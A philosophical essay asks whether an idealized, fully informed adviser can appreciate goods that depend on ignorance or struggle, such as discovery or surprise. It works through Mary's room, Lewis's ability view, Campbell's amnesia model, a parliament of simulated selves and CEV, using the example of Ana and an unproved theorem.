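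The postscript also considers judging each life separately, by the percentage of the person's preferences that it satisfies. That would avoid the difficulty, because no one would have to appreciate Ana's search to check whether she got what she wanted. But Bramble doubts that people's preferences about their own lives can carry authority if they know little about the alternatives. The case of the monk who has never had any idea of life outside the monastery suggests that Bramble is right, since the monk's life could score very well.

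The remaining possibility is that the adviser has a verdict and the verdict is biased. This is the conclusion that people who value struggle are likely to fear, because an adviser who undervalues discovery would hand Ana the proof. The four premises don't support it. An adviser who can't appreciate an option may overrate it as easily as underrate it, just as people who have never done research sometimes have a romantic idea of it. The post that crazy88 co-wrote makes the same point about advisers who lack the necessary experience: they may judge some aspect of a life to be more valuable than it is, or less. The charge of bias therefore needs a further premise:

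5. When the adviser cannot appreciate a good that depends on ignorance or struggle, it gives that good too little weight compared with the alternatives.

One of Sobel's 1994 arguments does imply a direction for the error. As the post describes it, an adviser used to its own perfection might conclude that the actual person is so limited as to be better off dead, much as people might judge their own lives after an accident that caused severe mental damage. The adviser would be responding to the contrast with its own condition, not to how good the life is. But this contrast would lower its opinion of Ana's whole life, whether or not anyone gives her the proof. The contrast would favour giving her the proof only if it counted more heavily against the search. Perhaps it would, since two years of being stuck would look especially bleak to a mind that is never stuck. But such a mind might also find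 the theorem trivial and see little benefit in Ana's having it sooner.

The difference between error and bias matters particularly for CEV. According to the post, CEV's role is to help an AI find out what is of value to people with reasonable but not necessarily perfect accuracy. It could tolerate some gaps, and some mistakes in different directions. But if premise 5 is true, the mistakes would not cancel out, and the AI would remove too much struggle from many people's lives.

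## Whether one must be ignorant to know what ignorance is like

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned, from a black-and-white monitor, every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something, and most people seem to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* reports a survey in which 82% of respondents said that Mary, while still in the room, would not know what it is like to see red.

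Jackson's target was physicalism, the view that all facts are physical. The objection to the ideal adviser relies only on the intuition behind his example. An adviser who knew every fact about surprise but had never been surprised would seem to be in Mary's position. It might even be worse off, because Mary can see color by leaving her room, whereas the more the adviser learns, the less there is left to surprise it.

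### Facts, abilities and acquaintance

Philosophers disagree about what Mary gains. If she gains information, as Jackson held, then an adviser who has never been surprised is not fully informed. Baker's version of the objection relies on this.

David Lewis denied that she gains any. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, discusses someone who has never tasted Vegemite, a yeast spread. On his view, knowing what it tastes like is being able to recognize the taste, imagine it, and use that imagining to predict one's own behaviour. For example, someone who has tasted Vegemite can easily tell whether they would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, lists the abilities as remembering, imagining and recognizing.

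Lewis compares people to a device with two separate faculties. One stores information and reasons about it, and the other makes a template of any pattern the device is exposed to. If the device has only a full description of a pattern, it has no template for it. Lewis says it lacks an ability but not information, or at most lacks the information in a usable form.

If he is right, an adviser who has never been surprised could be fully informed but might still be unable to imagine surprise. Railton's definition seems to supply the missing ability separately, since it gives A+ unlimited powers of imagination as well as all the facts. Lewis allowed that artificially produced "counterfeit traces" of an experience would do as well as the experience. Nobody can produce such traces in real life, but the ideal adviser is imaginary, so a theorist can give it any possible ability, as long as the theorist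 doesn't claim that the ability follows from knowing all the facts.

Earl Conee holds a third view, that Mary gains acquaintance, a direct familiarity with an experience that is neither knowledge of a fact nor an ability. This is the worst view for an adviser who has never been surprised, because neither more facts nor more abilities would make up for the lack. Conee argues against the ability view with the example of Martha, who is very good at visualizing shades between ones she has seen. She learns that cherry red lies midway between burgundy and fire red, so she is able to imagine it. But Conee argues that she doesn't know what seeing it is like until she actually imagines it. If he is right, the adviser has to imagine Ana's search and not merely be able to, which seems easy enough to require.

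An adviser who has once been surprised, but no longer can be, is much better placed on all three views to know what surprise is like. It has had whatever information surprise provides, it is acquainted with the feeling, and it can keep the abilities if its memory is good. All human beings start out ignorant, so an adviser built from one is never quite like Mary in her room.

### What the adviser remembers

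Premise 3 is false if it means that only someone who is ignorant or struggling now can know what that is like. Someone who knows how a match ended can remember the tension at half-time, and Mary would still know what red is like if she went back to her room.

If the claim is that a person must have been ignorant or struggling at some time to know what that is like, the adviser qualifies, because it started out as Ana. It can remember how the answer to a smaller problem once came to her on a bus, and how hard she found things that it would now find easy.

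Having an experience once may not teach a person very much, though. Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, argues that knowledge of what an experience is like comes in degrees, and uses an example from the philosopher Andrew Lee. Ms Scarlet has grown up without colour. Each day she spends five minutes with 100 labelled chips in different shades of red, then tries to identify the shades without their labels. She does very poorly on the first day but improves over the following weeks. Similarly, an adviser built from an experienced mathematician would know more about discovery than one built from a student who has solved one hard problem. A perfect memory would preserve what the student learned from that problem, but could not add to it.

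The adviser also has to judge a particular discovery, and remembering what discoveries are generally like may not be enough for this. How it would feel for Ana to find this proof depends on the two years before it, whether she had nearly given up, and what the idea turns out to be. Cath distinguishes grades of knowing what an experience is like, which help to show what the adviser knows.

| Grade | What the knowledge rests on | Example |
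| --- | --- | --- |
| Platinum | Having the experience now | Ana, as the last step of the proof falls into place |
| Gold | Having had it | The adviser, on being stuck for two years |
| Silver | Having had similar experiences | The adviser, on finding this proof, from Ana's smaller discoveries |
| Bronze | Descriptions alone | An adviser built from someone who has never discovered anything |

Whether the adviser's knowledge of the finding counts as silver or gold depends on how finely one sorts experiences. The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience is a source of the claim that people can't know some experiences in advance, but she applies it only to new kinds of experience. For her, a first taste of durian, a strong-smelling fruit, is a new kind of experience, and the next strawberry isn't. Kind (2018), in *What Imagination Teaches*, doubts that the line is clear. She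 imagines a climber who has already been up Kilimanjaro, used ice axes and oxygen masks, and stretched herself to the limit. Everest is another dangerous mountain to her, yet people who have climbed it say nothing prepares you for it. Ana's proof may be like Everest, a familiar kind of experience on an unfamiliar scale.

Becoming informed might also change how the adviser feels about what it remembers. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, argues against Rosati that the changes full information makes to a person's motives would be beneficial. This reasonably answers Rosati's worry about whether the adviser's judgments have authority, but it doesn't settle whether they are accurate, because a change can be good for someone and still make the past harder to recall as it was. A man who has got over his fear of exams is better off, but he may no longer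 see why he was so pleased to pass one. Real people reconstruct their past ignorance badly, although an idealized memory need not share this fault.

### What the adviser can imagine

Ana's memories of past discoveries don't fully show what the one she may make would be like, but she could imagine much of the rest. In what Kind calls imaginative scaffolding, a person starts from experiences they have had and adds to, subtracts from and modifies them. Someone who has hiked other desert trails and seen pictures of an oasis can work out what hiking to an oasis would be like. Paul thinks this fails for parenthood, because nothing in a childless person's life is close enough. Kind disagrees, because people who are not yet parents have loved their own parents, friends, partners and dogs, and she sees no reason why a skilled imaginer could not use these experiences to imagine a parent's love.

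She adds that most people hardly try. They see a friend with a newborn, wonder for a minute or so what it would be like to feel as the friend does, and conclude that they can't imagine it, though nobody would expect to learn a difficult table-tennis serve that quickly. As examples of what skilled imagining can achieve, she cites the inventor Nikola Tesla, who designed and ran devices in his head, and Satoshi Kamiya, who planned a paper dragon with a thousand scales by mentally unfolding the finished figure.

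These examples are impressive, but they are mostly about how objects behave, which is easier to check than whether someone has imagined a feeling correctly, because the parts either fit or don't. Kind's most relevant evidence is that a few people in her audiences said they had seriously tried to imagine parental love before becoming parents and had got it pretty much right. This is fairly weak support, since they were judging their earlier imaginings from memory afterwards. She also leaves open whether successful imaginers produce the same feeling in themselves or something else.

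Even so, imagination seems able to give partial knowledge. Cath describes an ambulance officer who has never been to war but has dealt with traumatic injuries and people in shock. With a veteran's account to guide her, she can imagine combat more accurately than someone who has only read the account. First-hand experience also isn't always an advantage. A person with severe aphantasia, who can't form mental images, may know a room well and still be worse at imagining looking around it than a good visualizer who has only seen a photograph of it.

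Some simple experiences, such as seeing red, may have no parts, and Cath thinks it plausible that in normal circumstances people can't imagine these without having had them. Kind isn't sure even of this, since untrained listeners hear a chord as a single sound and musicians learn to hear the notes. In any case, Ana's search is made up of false starts, dull afternoons, hopes, conversations and a lot of checking, and the adviser remembers most of these from her life so far.

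Ignorance does cause one special difficulty. In 2017 an Australian charity put virtual reality headsets on chief executives to give them a glimpse of homelessness. As Cath notes, one fault was that the executives knew that the experience wasn't real, that it would soon end and that they could leave at any time. An adviser imagining the rest of Ana's search is in a similar position because it knows how the search ends. It can imagine the false starts, but only while knowing that they are false.

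The exercise can still be useful, because one can imagine uncertainty without being uncertain, just as one can imagine pain without being in pain. Cath compares imagining to testing a model yacht in a wind tunnel, where the model differs from the yacht in many ways but still shows how it will perform. How useful the imagining is depends on whether it leaves out what the adviser has to judge. When an adviser who knows the final score imagines watching a match, the imagining leaves out nearly everything that makes the last ten minutes exciting. Imagining Ana's two years leaves out less, because much of what she goes through would feel the same if she had known that she would succeed.

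A perfect imagining, in Cath's sense, would be indistinguishable from the real experience to the person having it. If an adviser with unlimited imagination tried to put the missing part back by perfectly imagining not knowing the proof, it could not be aware of the proof at the same time. Mary would not have to lose awareness of anything she knows to perfectly imagine red, so unlimited imagination helps her more than it helps the adviser.

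### Whether the facts would be enough

In a 2006 dissertation defending a desire theory of well-being, Anton Tupa rejects premise 2 instead. He holds that an adviser could assess a life using only knowledge of facts, without taking up the point of view of the person living it. He finds it hard to see how knowing what something is like could be evaluative in any important way.

A person can know exactly how durian tastes and still wonder whether to order it, so knowing what an experience is like is different from judging whether it is worth having. People also judge many experiences they have never had. In *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, a reply to Paul, Friedman (2015) gives the example of being mauled by a shark. Hardly anyone knows exactly what this is like, but everyone can reasonably prefer to avoid it. Some people might conceivably feel ecstasy, but nobody takes that possibility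 seriously. Friedman makes a similar point about having children. Prospective parents already know a lot about the costs, their own wish to give someone life, and roughly how it will feel, and it is unclear why not knowing the exact feeling should matter so much.

The shark case is easy, however, because the options are so unequal that even a rough estimate gives the right answer. Ana's options are much closer in value, and a judge who knew only that finding the proof would feel very good might well choose wrongly.

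Tupa's side can reply that an adviser with all the facts would have more than a rough estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a 1958 example in which Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian with no compassion or piety watching people commemorate an armistice. Feigl supposed that the Martian could predict everything they would do and say. An adviser with this ability could predict how Ana would describe her discovery and what she would have given up for it. Knowing what an experience is like is useful to ordinary people partly because it helps them predict their own reactions, as with the second helping of Vegemite ice cream, but the Martian can predict reactions without that knowledge.

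This is the best case for the view that facts alone are enough, and it shows that the adviser needs first-hand knowledge less than premise 2 suggests. But suppose the adviser predicts that Ana would be glad of her life whether she found the proof or was given it. Each of these later Anas would have lived only one of the two lives, so the adviser would still have to decide between two favourable reports. A Martian adviser who has never cared about anything of the kind would have little to go on except how strongly each Ana puts it. On the evidential reading, such reports may be quite good evidence of what is good for Ana. The constitutive reading fits less well, because it relies on the adviser's own preference, and this adviser would only be passing on other people's preferences.

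### Whether God can know doubt

Philosophers of religion have argued about a harder case, a being who has never been ignorant. C. D. Broad raised a related problem in 1925. He imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill and the ability to perceive atoms, so it knows the structure of ammonia and what the gas does to the lining of a human nose. According to Broad, the archangel still could not predict the smell unless it had smelled ammonia or someone had told it.

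David Blumenfeld used a similar idea in a 1978 argument about God. To understand fear fully, he argued, one must have felt it, and to feel it one must believe that one is in danger. A being that knows it is all-powerful can't believe this, so it doesn't fully understand fear and is therefore not omniscient. Doubt and learning are even clearer examples, since omniscience rules them out directly.

Torin Alter replied in 2002 that God could come to understand such states indirectly, by perceiving them in creatures, combining simpler states in imagination, or having false memory traces of them, much like Lewis's counterfeit traces. Alter's reply shows that the step from "has never felt fear" to "does not understand fear" needs its own argument, and the same applies to premise 3.

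Linda Zagzebski goes further, arguing that an omniscient God must have what she calls omnisubjectivity, a complete grasp of every conscious state from the first-person perspective of the one who has it. On this view, God grasps your pain the way you do. In *Omnisubjectivity*, Zagzebski applies the view to beliefs and desires as well as pains, and to animals as well as people. Hasker (2025), in *Omnisubjectivity*, stresses that this grasp is supposed to be as direct as a person's own. Zagzebski offers three models of how it might work. One resembles human empathy, another resembles perception, and the third is panentheism, roughly the view that creatures exist within God. In later work she concludes that God is a co-subject of every conscious state she has.

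Doubt is an awkward case for this idea, because if God grasped Ana's doubt about her theorem exactly and only as she does, God would be in doubt about it too. On the empathy model, as the Diversity Reading List's *Zagzebski, Linda. Omnisubjectivity* explains, a God with perfect empathy is aware that the state is a "copy", and so doesn't mistakenly think that God is the creature. God could then have a copy of Ana's doubt and also know whether the theorem is true. The co-subject view seems harder to combine with omniscience, because a being that knows everything would share Ana's actual state of not knowing, not just have a copy of it.

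For an ideal adviser, an accurate copy of Ana's feeling would be enough. The adviser has to compare her search with the alternative, and someone entirely absorbed in the search couldn't do that. Ana has the feeling at first hand, but she doesn't know whether she will succeed or what she would do with the time she might save. People who compare two holidays or two illnesses do so from outside both. They need to remember how each one felt, and knowing which is which doesn't hinder them. So an adviser who grasps ignorance "as if" from inside can still weigh it. A poor copy would disqualify the adviser, though. Zagzebski's God has perfect copies by definition, but a theory that starts from a human being has to explain how the adviser gets them.

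### What is left of premise 3

Premise 3 fails as a claim about ignorance and difficulty in general, because any adviser built from a human being has known both. A narrower version survives:

3a. A person can know exactly what a particular period of ignorance or struggle is like, including how it ends, only if they have gone through it or remember it as if they had.

The second half of 3a allows for counterfeit traces. Without such memories, an adviser can still use similar experiences, imagination and other people's accounts to form an approximate idea of what an experience is like, and an experienced mathematician's adviser will form a better one than a beginner's. The original objection therefore also needs a stricter premise 2, that appreciating an option requires knowing exactly what it is like. That requirement is too strict for the shark example, and probably for most choices between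 a great good and a small one. It is more plausible when the options are nearly equal, as Ana's may be, because a small mistake about how the discovery would feel could then reverse the verdict.

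## Letting the adviser live each life, with or without its memories

If a person must go through a period of ignorance or struggle to know exactly what it is like, the obvious remedy is to have the adviser go through it too. Because the adviser is imaginary, a theorist can suppose that it lives every life Ana might lead and then gives its verdict. How well this works depends on what the adviser remembers while living each one.

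### Keeping the memories

On the serial model, the adviser lives the possible lives one after another and remembers the earlier ones. Campbell rejects this model because remembering earlier lives would change how the adviser experiences later ones. If all the lives someone might lead included 1963, the news of John F. Kennedy's assassination would shock the adviser in the first life, as it would shock the person. In every later life that includes the assassination, the adviser would have expected it for years and so would not learn how the news feels to someone living that life.

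Memory would also change what the adviser does. An adviser that had found Ana's proof in one life would write it down at the start of the next, and would then no longer be living a life that Ana could lead. A theorist could prevent this by making the adviser a passenger, who experiences Ana's life without making her choices. Campbell allows either arrangement in his model. But a passenger who remembered the proof would still know that each of Ana's false starts was going to fail, so it would never share her hope that one of them might work.

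The order of the lives would matter too. Sobel's careful ice cream taster can clean their palate between flavours, but an adviser with a perfect memory can't forget one life before living the next. If it lives Ana's search first, it gets the whole discovery, but it has nothing left to learn when someone hands it the proof in the next life. That is a loss, because reading a beautiful proof for the first time also depends on ignorance. If the adviser lives the lives in the opposite order, it enjoys the reading but misses the discovery. Either way, the first life has an advantage that has nothing to do with how good it is for Ana.

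The serial model works best for physical effort. If each life comes with its own body, the last miles of a marathon hurt as much in the fifth life as in the first. Tedious checking also stays tedious, and a match can stay suspenseful if its result varies between lives, because the adviser would know only how often each side wins. But the adviser could not have a first kiss if it had kissed someone in an earlier life, or find out whether it can manage a hard climb if it had already tried one like it. It also could not live as a monk who has never thought of any other life if it remembered living one.

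### Losing them and getting them back

On the amnesia model, the adviser forgets everything before each life and recovers all the memories at the end. In their post on ideal advisers and CEV, Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88 report that Sobel considered this the most plausible way for an adviser to get the experience it needs. The model is a direct reply to premise 4, the claim that full information and unlimited powers rule out ignorance and difficulty. They rule these out only while the adviser has them, and this adviser is ignorant while it lives the lives and informed when it gives its verdict.

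In Ana's case, the adviser has to lose its unlimited powers of reasoning as well as its memories, or it would find her proof within minutes. Campbell's version meets this requirement because his adviser has the same experience as the person whose life it enters.

1. Choose a moment in a person's life. The candidates are all the courses that the life could take from then on.
2. The adviser enters one of these lives, either at birth or at the chosen moment, and lives it to the end. Meanwhile it does not remember being an adviser or having lived any other life.
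3. When the life ends, the adviser recovers its memories. Campbell compares this to waking from a vivid dream, remembering it along with earlier dreams, and knowing which experiences were dreams.
4. The adviser recalls how each moment felt at the time, whatever the person came to think of it later.
5. It compares the lives two at a time and judges which was more satisfying, meaning which felt better on the whole. It can re-enter any life as often as it likes.

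The last step lets the adviser have exactly the same experience again, which no real taster can do. Someone who has forgotten the fifth of thirty-one ice cream flavours can try it again, but not with the same appetite.

While living the lives, this adviser can have any good that depends on ignorance or effort, even the monk's undivided life. The remaining question is how well it can judge those goods afterwards.

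### Scoring the lives

Campbell uses a scoring system to turn the comparisons into a ranking. A life gets two points for each comparison it wins, one point if the adviser can't confidently say which life was more satisfying, and none if it loses. He calls the uncertain result rough equality. One life can be roughly equal to a second, and the second to a third, even though the first is clearly better than the third.

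Suppose Ana has three possible lives. In X she finds the proof after two years, in Y someone gives it to her now, and in Z she drops the problem and works on something else. The adviser can't tell whether X or Y is more satisfying, or whether Y or Z is, but it is sure that X is more satisfying than Z.

| Life | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X, finding the proof | | 1 | 2 | 3 |
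| Y, being given it | 1 | | 1 | 2 |
| Z, dropping the problem | 0 | 1 | | 1 |

X scores higher than Y even though the adviser could not tell them apart directly. Without Z, they would have tied at one point each. Adding Z breaks the tie because the adviser can tell Z from X but not from Y, which is evidence that X is higher on the scale.

This inference is sound if the adviser needs the same difference in satisfaction to separate any two lives. With *n* lives, a life's score is

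(*n* − 1) + wins − losses.

A more satisfying life then beats every life that a less satisfying one beats, and loses only to lives that also beat the less satisfying one, so its score is at least as high.

The assumption might fail for the lives that matter most here. Suppose Ana's search is more satisfying than three quieter lives, but so different that the adviser is unsure how it compares with any of them. The search scores 3. If the adviser can easily rank the quieter lives, they score 5, 3 and 1. The search ties with the second-best quiet life, although it is better than all three. It would also have scored 3 if it had been the worst of the four and the adviser had been just as unsure. Uncertainty therefore moves an unusual life towards the middle of the ranking, whether it is very good or very bad.

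Campbell would probably reply that two experiences are hard to compare only when they are close in satisfaction. He considers an hour of playing catch with one's son and a good Thai meal, which may seem impossible to rank. If the meal gets steadily worse, with a hair in the food, then a huffy waiter and too much spice, the game of catch at some point becomes plainly better. This is a convincing argument that both experiences belong on one scale. But the meal may have to get much worse before the ranking is clear, and until then the adviser remains unsure. Re-entering both lives should narrow this range of uncertainty, though not necessarily equally for every pair of experiences.

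### What a satisfaction ranking leaves out

Campbell asks the adviser which life is most satisfying, not which life it wants for the person. He thinks the answers could differ, since the most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, which most people would hopefully not want for themselves however well informed they were. His ranking measures only what he calls phenomenal well-being, or how well a life goes from the inside.

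Surprise and suspense score well in such a ranking, because most of their value lies in the experience. Discovery and achievement count only for how they feel. If Ana's colleagues concealed a fatal error in her proof and she never learned of it, her life could score the same as if the proof were correct. Campbell accepts this consequence. He even agrees that the most satisfying life might be one spent attached to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people whatever experiences they desire while they float in a tank. He suggests that a fuller theory of well-being might start with his ranking and then lower the scores of lives that are immoral or inauthentic.

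The ranking also counts struggle moment by moment. Two years of frustration count in full, even if Ana is later glad of them, and her gladness counts only for as long as she feels it. Campbell defends counting even brief discomforts by comparing them to pennies, which are worth little individually but add up. Yet he admits that he would rather eat squash, which he despises, before dessert than after it, even if that meant a less appetizing dessert. Ana may feel the same about a struggle that ends in success. If so, an accurate satisfaction ranking still doesn't settle what the adviser should want for her.

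### Recalling a life and living it

When the amnesia ends, the adviser looks back on each life with the outlook of someone who has lived them all. As Muehlhauser and crazy88 explain, Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life from this outlook may be very unlike living it, so the adviser may be unable to evaluate that life adequately. For example, the adviser experienced each of Ana's possible first kisses as a first kiss, but by the end remembers dozens of them.

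Campbell has a good reply where feelings are concerned. What strikes someone about an evening depends on their traits at the time. At a dinner with friends, he might notice the dessert and a kind gesture from someone who is usually unkind. Another guest would notice other things, but anyone who experienced the dinner exactly as he did would notice what he noticed. The adviser's own traits are not active while it lives a life, so they can distort only its memory afterwards. Campbell thinks an idealized memory and repeated comparisons should correct that distortion.

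But an adviser who has to want something for Ana also needs an attitude towards what it remembers, and its knowledge can change this attitude without altering the memory. In an example from one of Campbell's footnotes, two lives are identical until the last year, when the woman discovers her husband's infidelities in one and stays happily unaware in the other. An adviser comparing them knows that the happier life rests on a delusion, and may prefer the other for that reason. This is partly why Campbell's procedure doesn't rely on the adviser's preferences.

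Whether the change in attitude is a mistake depends on the case. Discovering that a husband has been unfaithful is a good reason to think less of the marriage, and theories of well-being idealize people partly to correct for this kind of ignorance. But knowing the final score is no reason to think less of an exciting match, so if the adviser perfectly remembers the excitement and now finds it silly, its knowledge has made its judgment worse. Ana's months of hope for an approach that later failed lie somewhere between these cases, since the hope was mistaken but perhaps no worse for that.

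A theorist who wanted to keep the corrections and remove the distortions would need to know in advance which goods should still seem good once the truth is out, which is much of what the adviser was supposed to work out. Sobel's objection is therefore harder to answer than a worry about memory, because stipulating a better memory doesn't help. But the objection doesn't show that the adviser will undervalue the search. An adviser who knows that the search succeeds might look back on the bad months too fondly.

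### Whether the adviser would stay sane

Sobel also suggests that the process might drive the adviser mad. A theorist could stipulate that the adviser stays sane, just as Railton stipulates unlimited imagination. But Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that any version of a person similar enough to represent them might go mad. If so, a version that stayed sane would be too different for its wishes to be a standard for that person's good.

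Neither side has much evidence about what would happen, because nobody has recovered the memories of a thousand lives. The danger probably grows with the number of lives, but Ana's adviser needs only two or three. Remembering both a life in which she found the proof and one in which someone gave it to her might be strange but not devastating. The worry is much more serious for an adviser that has to compare every life open to a newborn, including some dreadful ones.

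Lewis's counterfeit traces partly solve the problem. If the adviser needs only accurate memories, a theorist could supply them without making it live the lives, but the adviser would still have to cope with the memories.

### Boredom

Loeb's objection that repetition can leave people bored, bitter or indifferent is a serious problem for the serial model. Campbell replies that with amnesia, every repetition is like the first. He considers the counter-example of a brand of vanilla ice cream that people tire of even though it tastes the same every day. He answers that people who have tired of it enjoy it less while eating it. An adviser who relives eating one particular bowl has the original enjoyment each time, because the weariness was not part of that experience.

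Campbell adds that the adviser could hardly tire of remembering a life, since it can't tire of the life itself. This is less convincing, because a couple can tire of the story of how they met even though they met only once. Such weariness wouldn't affect a rating of how satisfying the meeting was, but it could affect what an adviser wants for someone else who has yet to have the experience.

### An adviser without a character

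Rosati doubts that an adviser able to appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one would have any character of its own on which to base a preference between them. Norlin explains that when someone freely points out their friends' faults, the adviser has to empathize with the friends to grasp the discomfort this causes, even if the person it advises never does.

Amnesia makes it easier for the adviser to live both lives, because it can be sympathetic in one and obtuse in the other. The problem returns when the adviser wakes up and has to have a particular character. Campbell considers an adviser that is obtuse whenever it is awake, and suggests that living from so many points of view would make it less obtuse. That seems likely, but it partly concedes Rosati's point. If the process makes an obtuse man's adviser sympathetic, the adviser may prefer a sympathetic life because of that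 change.

Campbell can avoid the issue in his own ranking. He holds that the satisfaction is already in the lives, so any adviser with the right experiences should rank them in roughly the same way, whatever its original character. He thinks that telling which of two experiences felt better is so simple that even a laboratory rat might do it by pressing levers. Such an adviser needs no character, but for that reason it can't say what Ana, with her particular concerns, has most reason to care about.

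Defenders of the advice model need an adviser that cares about things as Ana does. They can draw on Beaulieu's argument that a person's ideals about what kind of person to be are already among that person's motives. If Ana's ideals include being someone who works things out for herself, her adviser could start with that ideal and ask which life fits it. This works only if the ideal survives the process, but Ana's probably would, because both lives are those of a mathematician with much the same temperament. The monk's case is harder because the cloister and the garden might give him quite different ideals, and he has never considered which he would rather have. Rosati's objection therefore threatens judgments about innocence and undivided lives far more than judgments about surprises, matches or proofs.

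### A parliament of selves

Muehlhauser and crazy88 propose dividing the work among several advisers. Their model, based on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, simulates many versions of a person, starting from different times in the person's life and following different paths of development. Some of these versions then form a parliament, where they vote on choices and trade with one another.

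Their proposal is partly a response to another of Sobel's objections, which he calls the problem of too many voices. A woman's outlook changes over her life, so the ideal advisers based on her at five, twenty and fifty may disagree, and choosing one of them looks arbitrary. A parliament lets them decide jointly. It also avoids the two problems with recovering memories, because no member has to forget a life or suddenly remember a thousand of them.

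Ana's parliament could include one member who found the proof, another who searched for years and failed, and a third who was given it. Between them they would know at first hand what each experience was like. They could also know the effort at first hand, as long as the programmers did not give them powers that would have made the work easy. The monk's parliament could even include a man who spent his whole life in the monastery without thinking of leaving. But once he met the cook and the gardener, he would know about other lives, and he too would be speaking from memory.

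The drawback is that no member has lived every life. The member who found the proof and the member who received it can each only guess what the other's experience was like. Muehlhauser and crazy88 accept that this might be fatal to a theory of what makes something good for a person, but they think it may be tolerable in CEV, which does not need perfect accuracy.

Voting does not remove the need for a comparison. Suppose the parliament has ten members who searched, six of whom succeeded, and ten who received the proof. If the six vote for the search and everyone else votes for the gift, the gift wins by fourteen votes to six. That result reflects the risk of failure, which is relevant, but also the choice to appoint ten members of each kind. It doesn't measure how much the discovery meant to the six.

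Trading votes could improve on this. The six might win over five other members by offering their votes on questions those members care about more. A good that mattered greatly to a few could then outweigh one that mattered slightly to many. But how much the six should offer depends on how much worse off they would have been with the gift, and none of them has lived that life. They may simply be attached to the life that made them who they are.

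The model has other difficulties, some of which Muehlhauser and crazy88 raise themselves. If most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad". Simulations accurate enough to be useful might be beings with moral claims. And members used to a very high level of existence might still look down on an ordinary life, as Sobel feared a single adviser would.

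As a compromise, each member could live two lives, with amnesia between them. Ana's three lives would require three members, one for each pair. One member would have both found the proof and received it, and could compare the two directly with less to remember than an adviser who had lived every life. But that member would still be looking back on the search after learning how it ended.

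## Whether the adviser can want for someone else what it cannot enjoy

A detective novel will not surprise a reader who has just finished it, and she may not want to reread it. But she can still lend it to a friend and keep the ending secret, without having to forget it herself.

The ideal adviser could treat Ana in the same way. On the advice model, it doesn't matter that the adviser has no interest in looking for a proof it already has. It can want her to find the proof, and therefore want nobody to give it to her. This is probably the best reply to the whole objection, because it relies on something people do all the time, such as when parents hide presents or teachers hold back solutions.

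The reasoning isn't difficult either. In the discussion under *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*, the post's author imagines an adviser who knows a subject thoroughly and finds it fascinating. The adviser can suppose that he had never heard of it and conclude that, in that case, he should take a course. He uses his knowledge of the subject but, within the supposition, doesn't infer "I know this" from "this is true".

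Suikkanen, in *The advice models of happiness*, solves a similar problem. On some theories, happy people are those who judge that their lives are going according to plan. Fred Feldman objected that a happily spontaneous person has no plan, and that making one would end her spontaneity. Suikkanen has an idealized version of her make the plan and compare her life with it, so she can stay spontaneous. Similarly, the adviser can know Ana's proof while Ana remains ignorant of it.

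But the reply shows only that the adviser can want Ana to search for the proof, not that it can tell how much the search is worth. The friend's recommendation is useful because she once read the novel without knowing the ending. Someone who has read only a plot summary can keep the secret just as well, but her opinion of the surprise is much less useful. Ana's adviser is somewhere between the two because it remembers finding smaller proofs but not this one.

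### By what standard the adviser adjusts its wishes

Shemmer asks how the adviser gets from what it wants for itself to what it wants for the actual person. Wanting something for someone else is not enough to make it good for them. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but this reflects John's goals, not the neighbour's good. If an adviser wants a life of leisure for itself but a life of hard work for the actual person, Shemmer thinks we should conclude that the adviser has a perverse desire to see its counterpart suffer, not that hard work is good for that person.

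This is uncomfortably close to Ana's case, in which an adviser with no theorems left to prove wants her to go on working. That wish alone could come from a good teacher, a sadist, or someone with other priorities. *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* raises this problem for a method in which a spectator compares lives by imagining being in each person's position. The spectator might prefer one life for moral reasons unrelated to well-being. Ana's adviser might likewise want her to have the theorem today because engineers need it.

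Railton asks what the adviser would want if it found itself in Ana's position. This wording offers some protection, because few people would recommend pointless suffering that they would have to undergo themselves. But it doesn't settle which aims the adviser should bring to her position. If the adviser keeps its own aims, it might ask for the proof at once, as someone used to driving might still want a car after moving to a village where everyone is happy to walk.

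One could instead have the adviser want for Ana everything it wants for itself, except what she would not enjoy. Shemmer's example is an expensive wine that the adviser loves but that would not give the actual person enough pleasure to justify the price. He objects that this explanation is circular, because it relies on pleasure and well-being, which the theory is meant to analyse. Whether a pleasure justifies its price is already a judgment about what is good for someone, so the objection is convincing on that point. It is less convincing about pleasure itself, because whether Ana would enjoy something looks like an ordinary psychological fact, unless one also holds, as Shemmer thinks a desire theorist should, that desire explains what pleasure is.

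The proposal's more important fault here is that it only removes desires the adviser has for itself, and the adviser never wanted to find the proof for itself.

Stipulating that the adviser is benevolent would rule out the sadist, but Shemmer points out that to be benevolent towards someone is to intend to promote their well-being. Defining Ana's good as whatever a benevolent adviser would want for her is therefore circular. The stipulation is harmless on the evidential reading, just as patients can sensibly prefer doctors who want them to get well without defining health as what doctors want. But even then, benevolence doesn't make the adviser's estimates any better, so a kind adviser who failed to appreciate discovery would still hand Ana the proof.

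Suikkanen's account of happiness suggests a more promising standard, which is to rank the person's own concerns by how central they are to her. He applies it to two of Feldman's cases. Luckless has had a painful condition since birth, and his idealized version includes freedom from pain in his plan because Luckless cares about it so deeply, even though he can't have it. Mr Chipper is as healthy, wealthy and wise as anyone can be and might like to be more so, but this is only a passing wish, so his idealized version leaves it out of his plan.

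If working things out for herself is one of Ana's central concerns, this standard favours the search, and the adviser doesn't need to know how finding the proof would feel. But the standard takes her concerns largely as they are, which is what idealization was meant to avoid. She may care so much about finding proofs because she has never tried anything else, and the monk has no concern at all about gardens.

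### Advice that a person could accept

Shemmer requires that the adviser be able, in principle, to justify its advice to the person who receives it. Otherwise, he argues, the advice becomes an imposition. The person need not understand the justification herself, as long as someone she has good reason to trust could.

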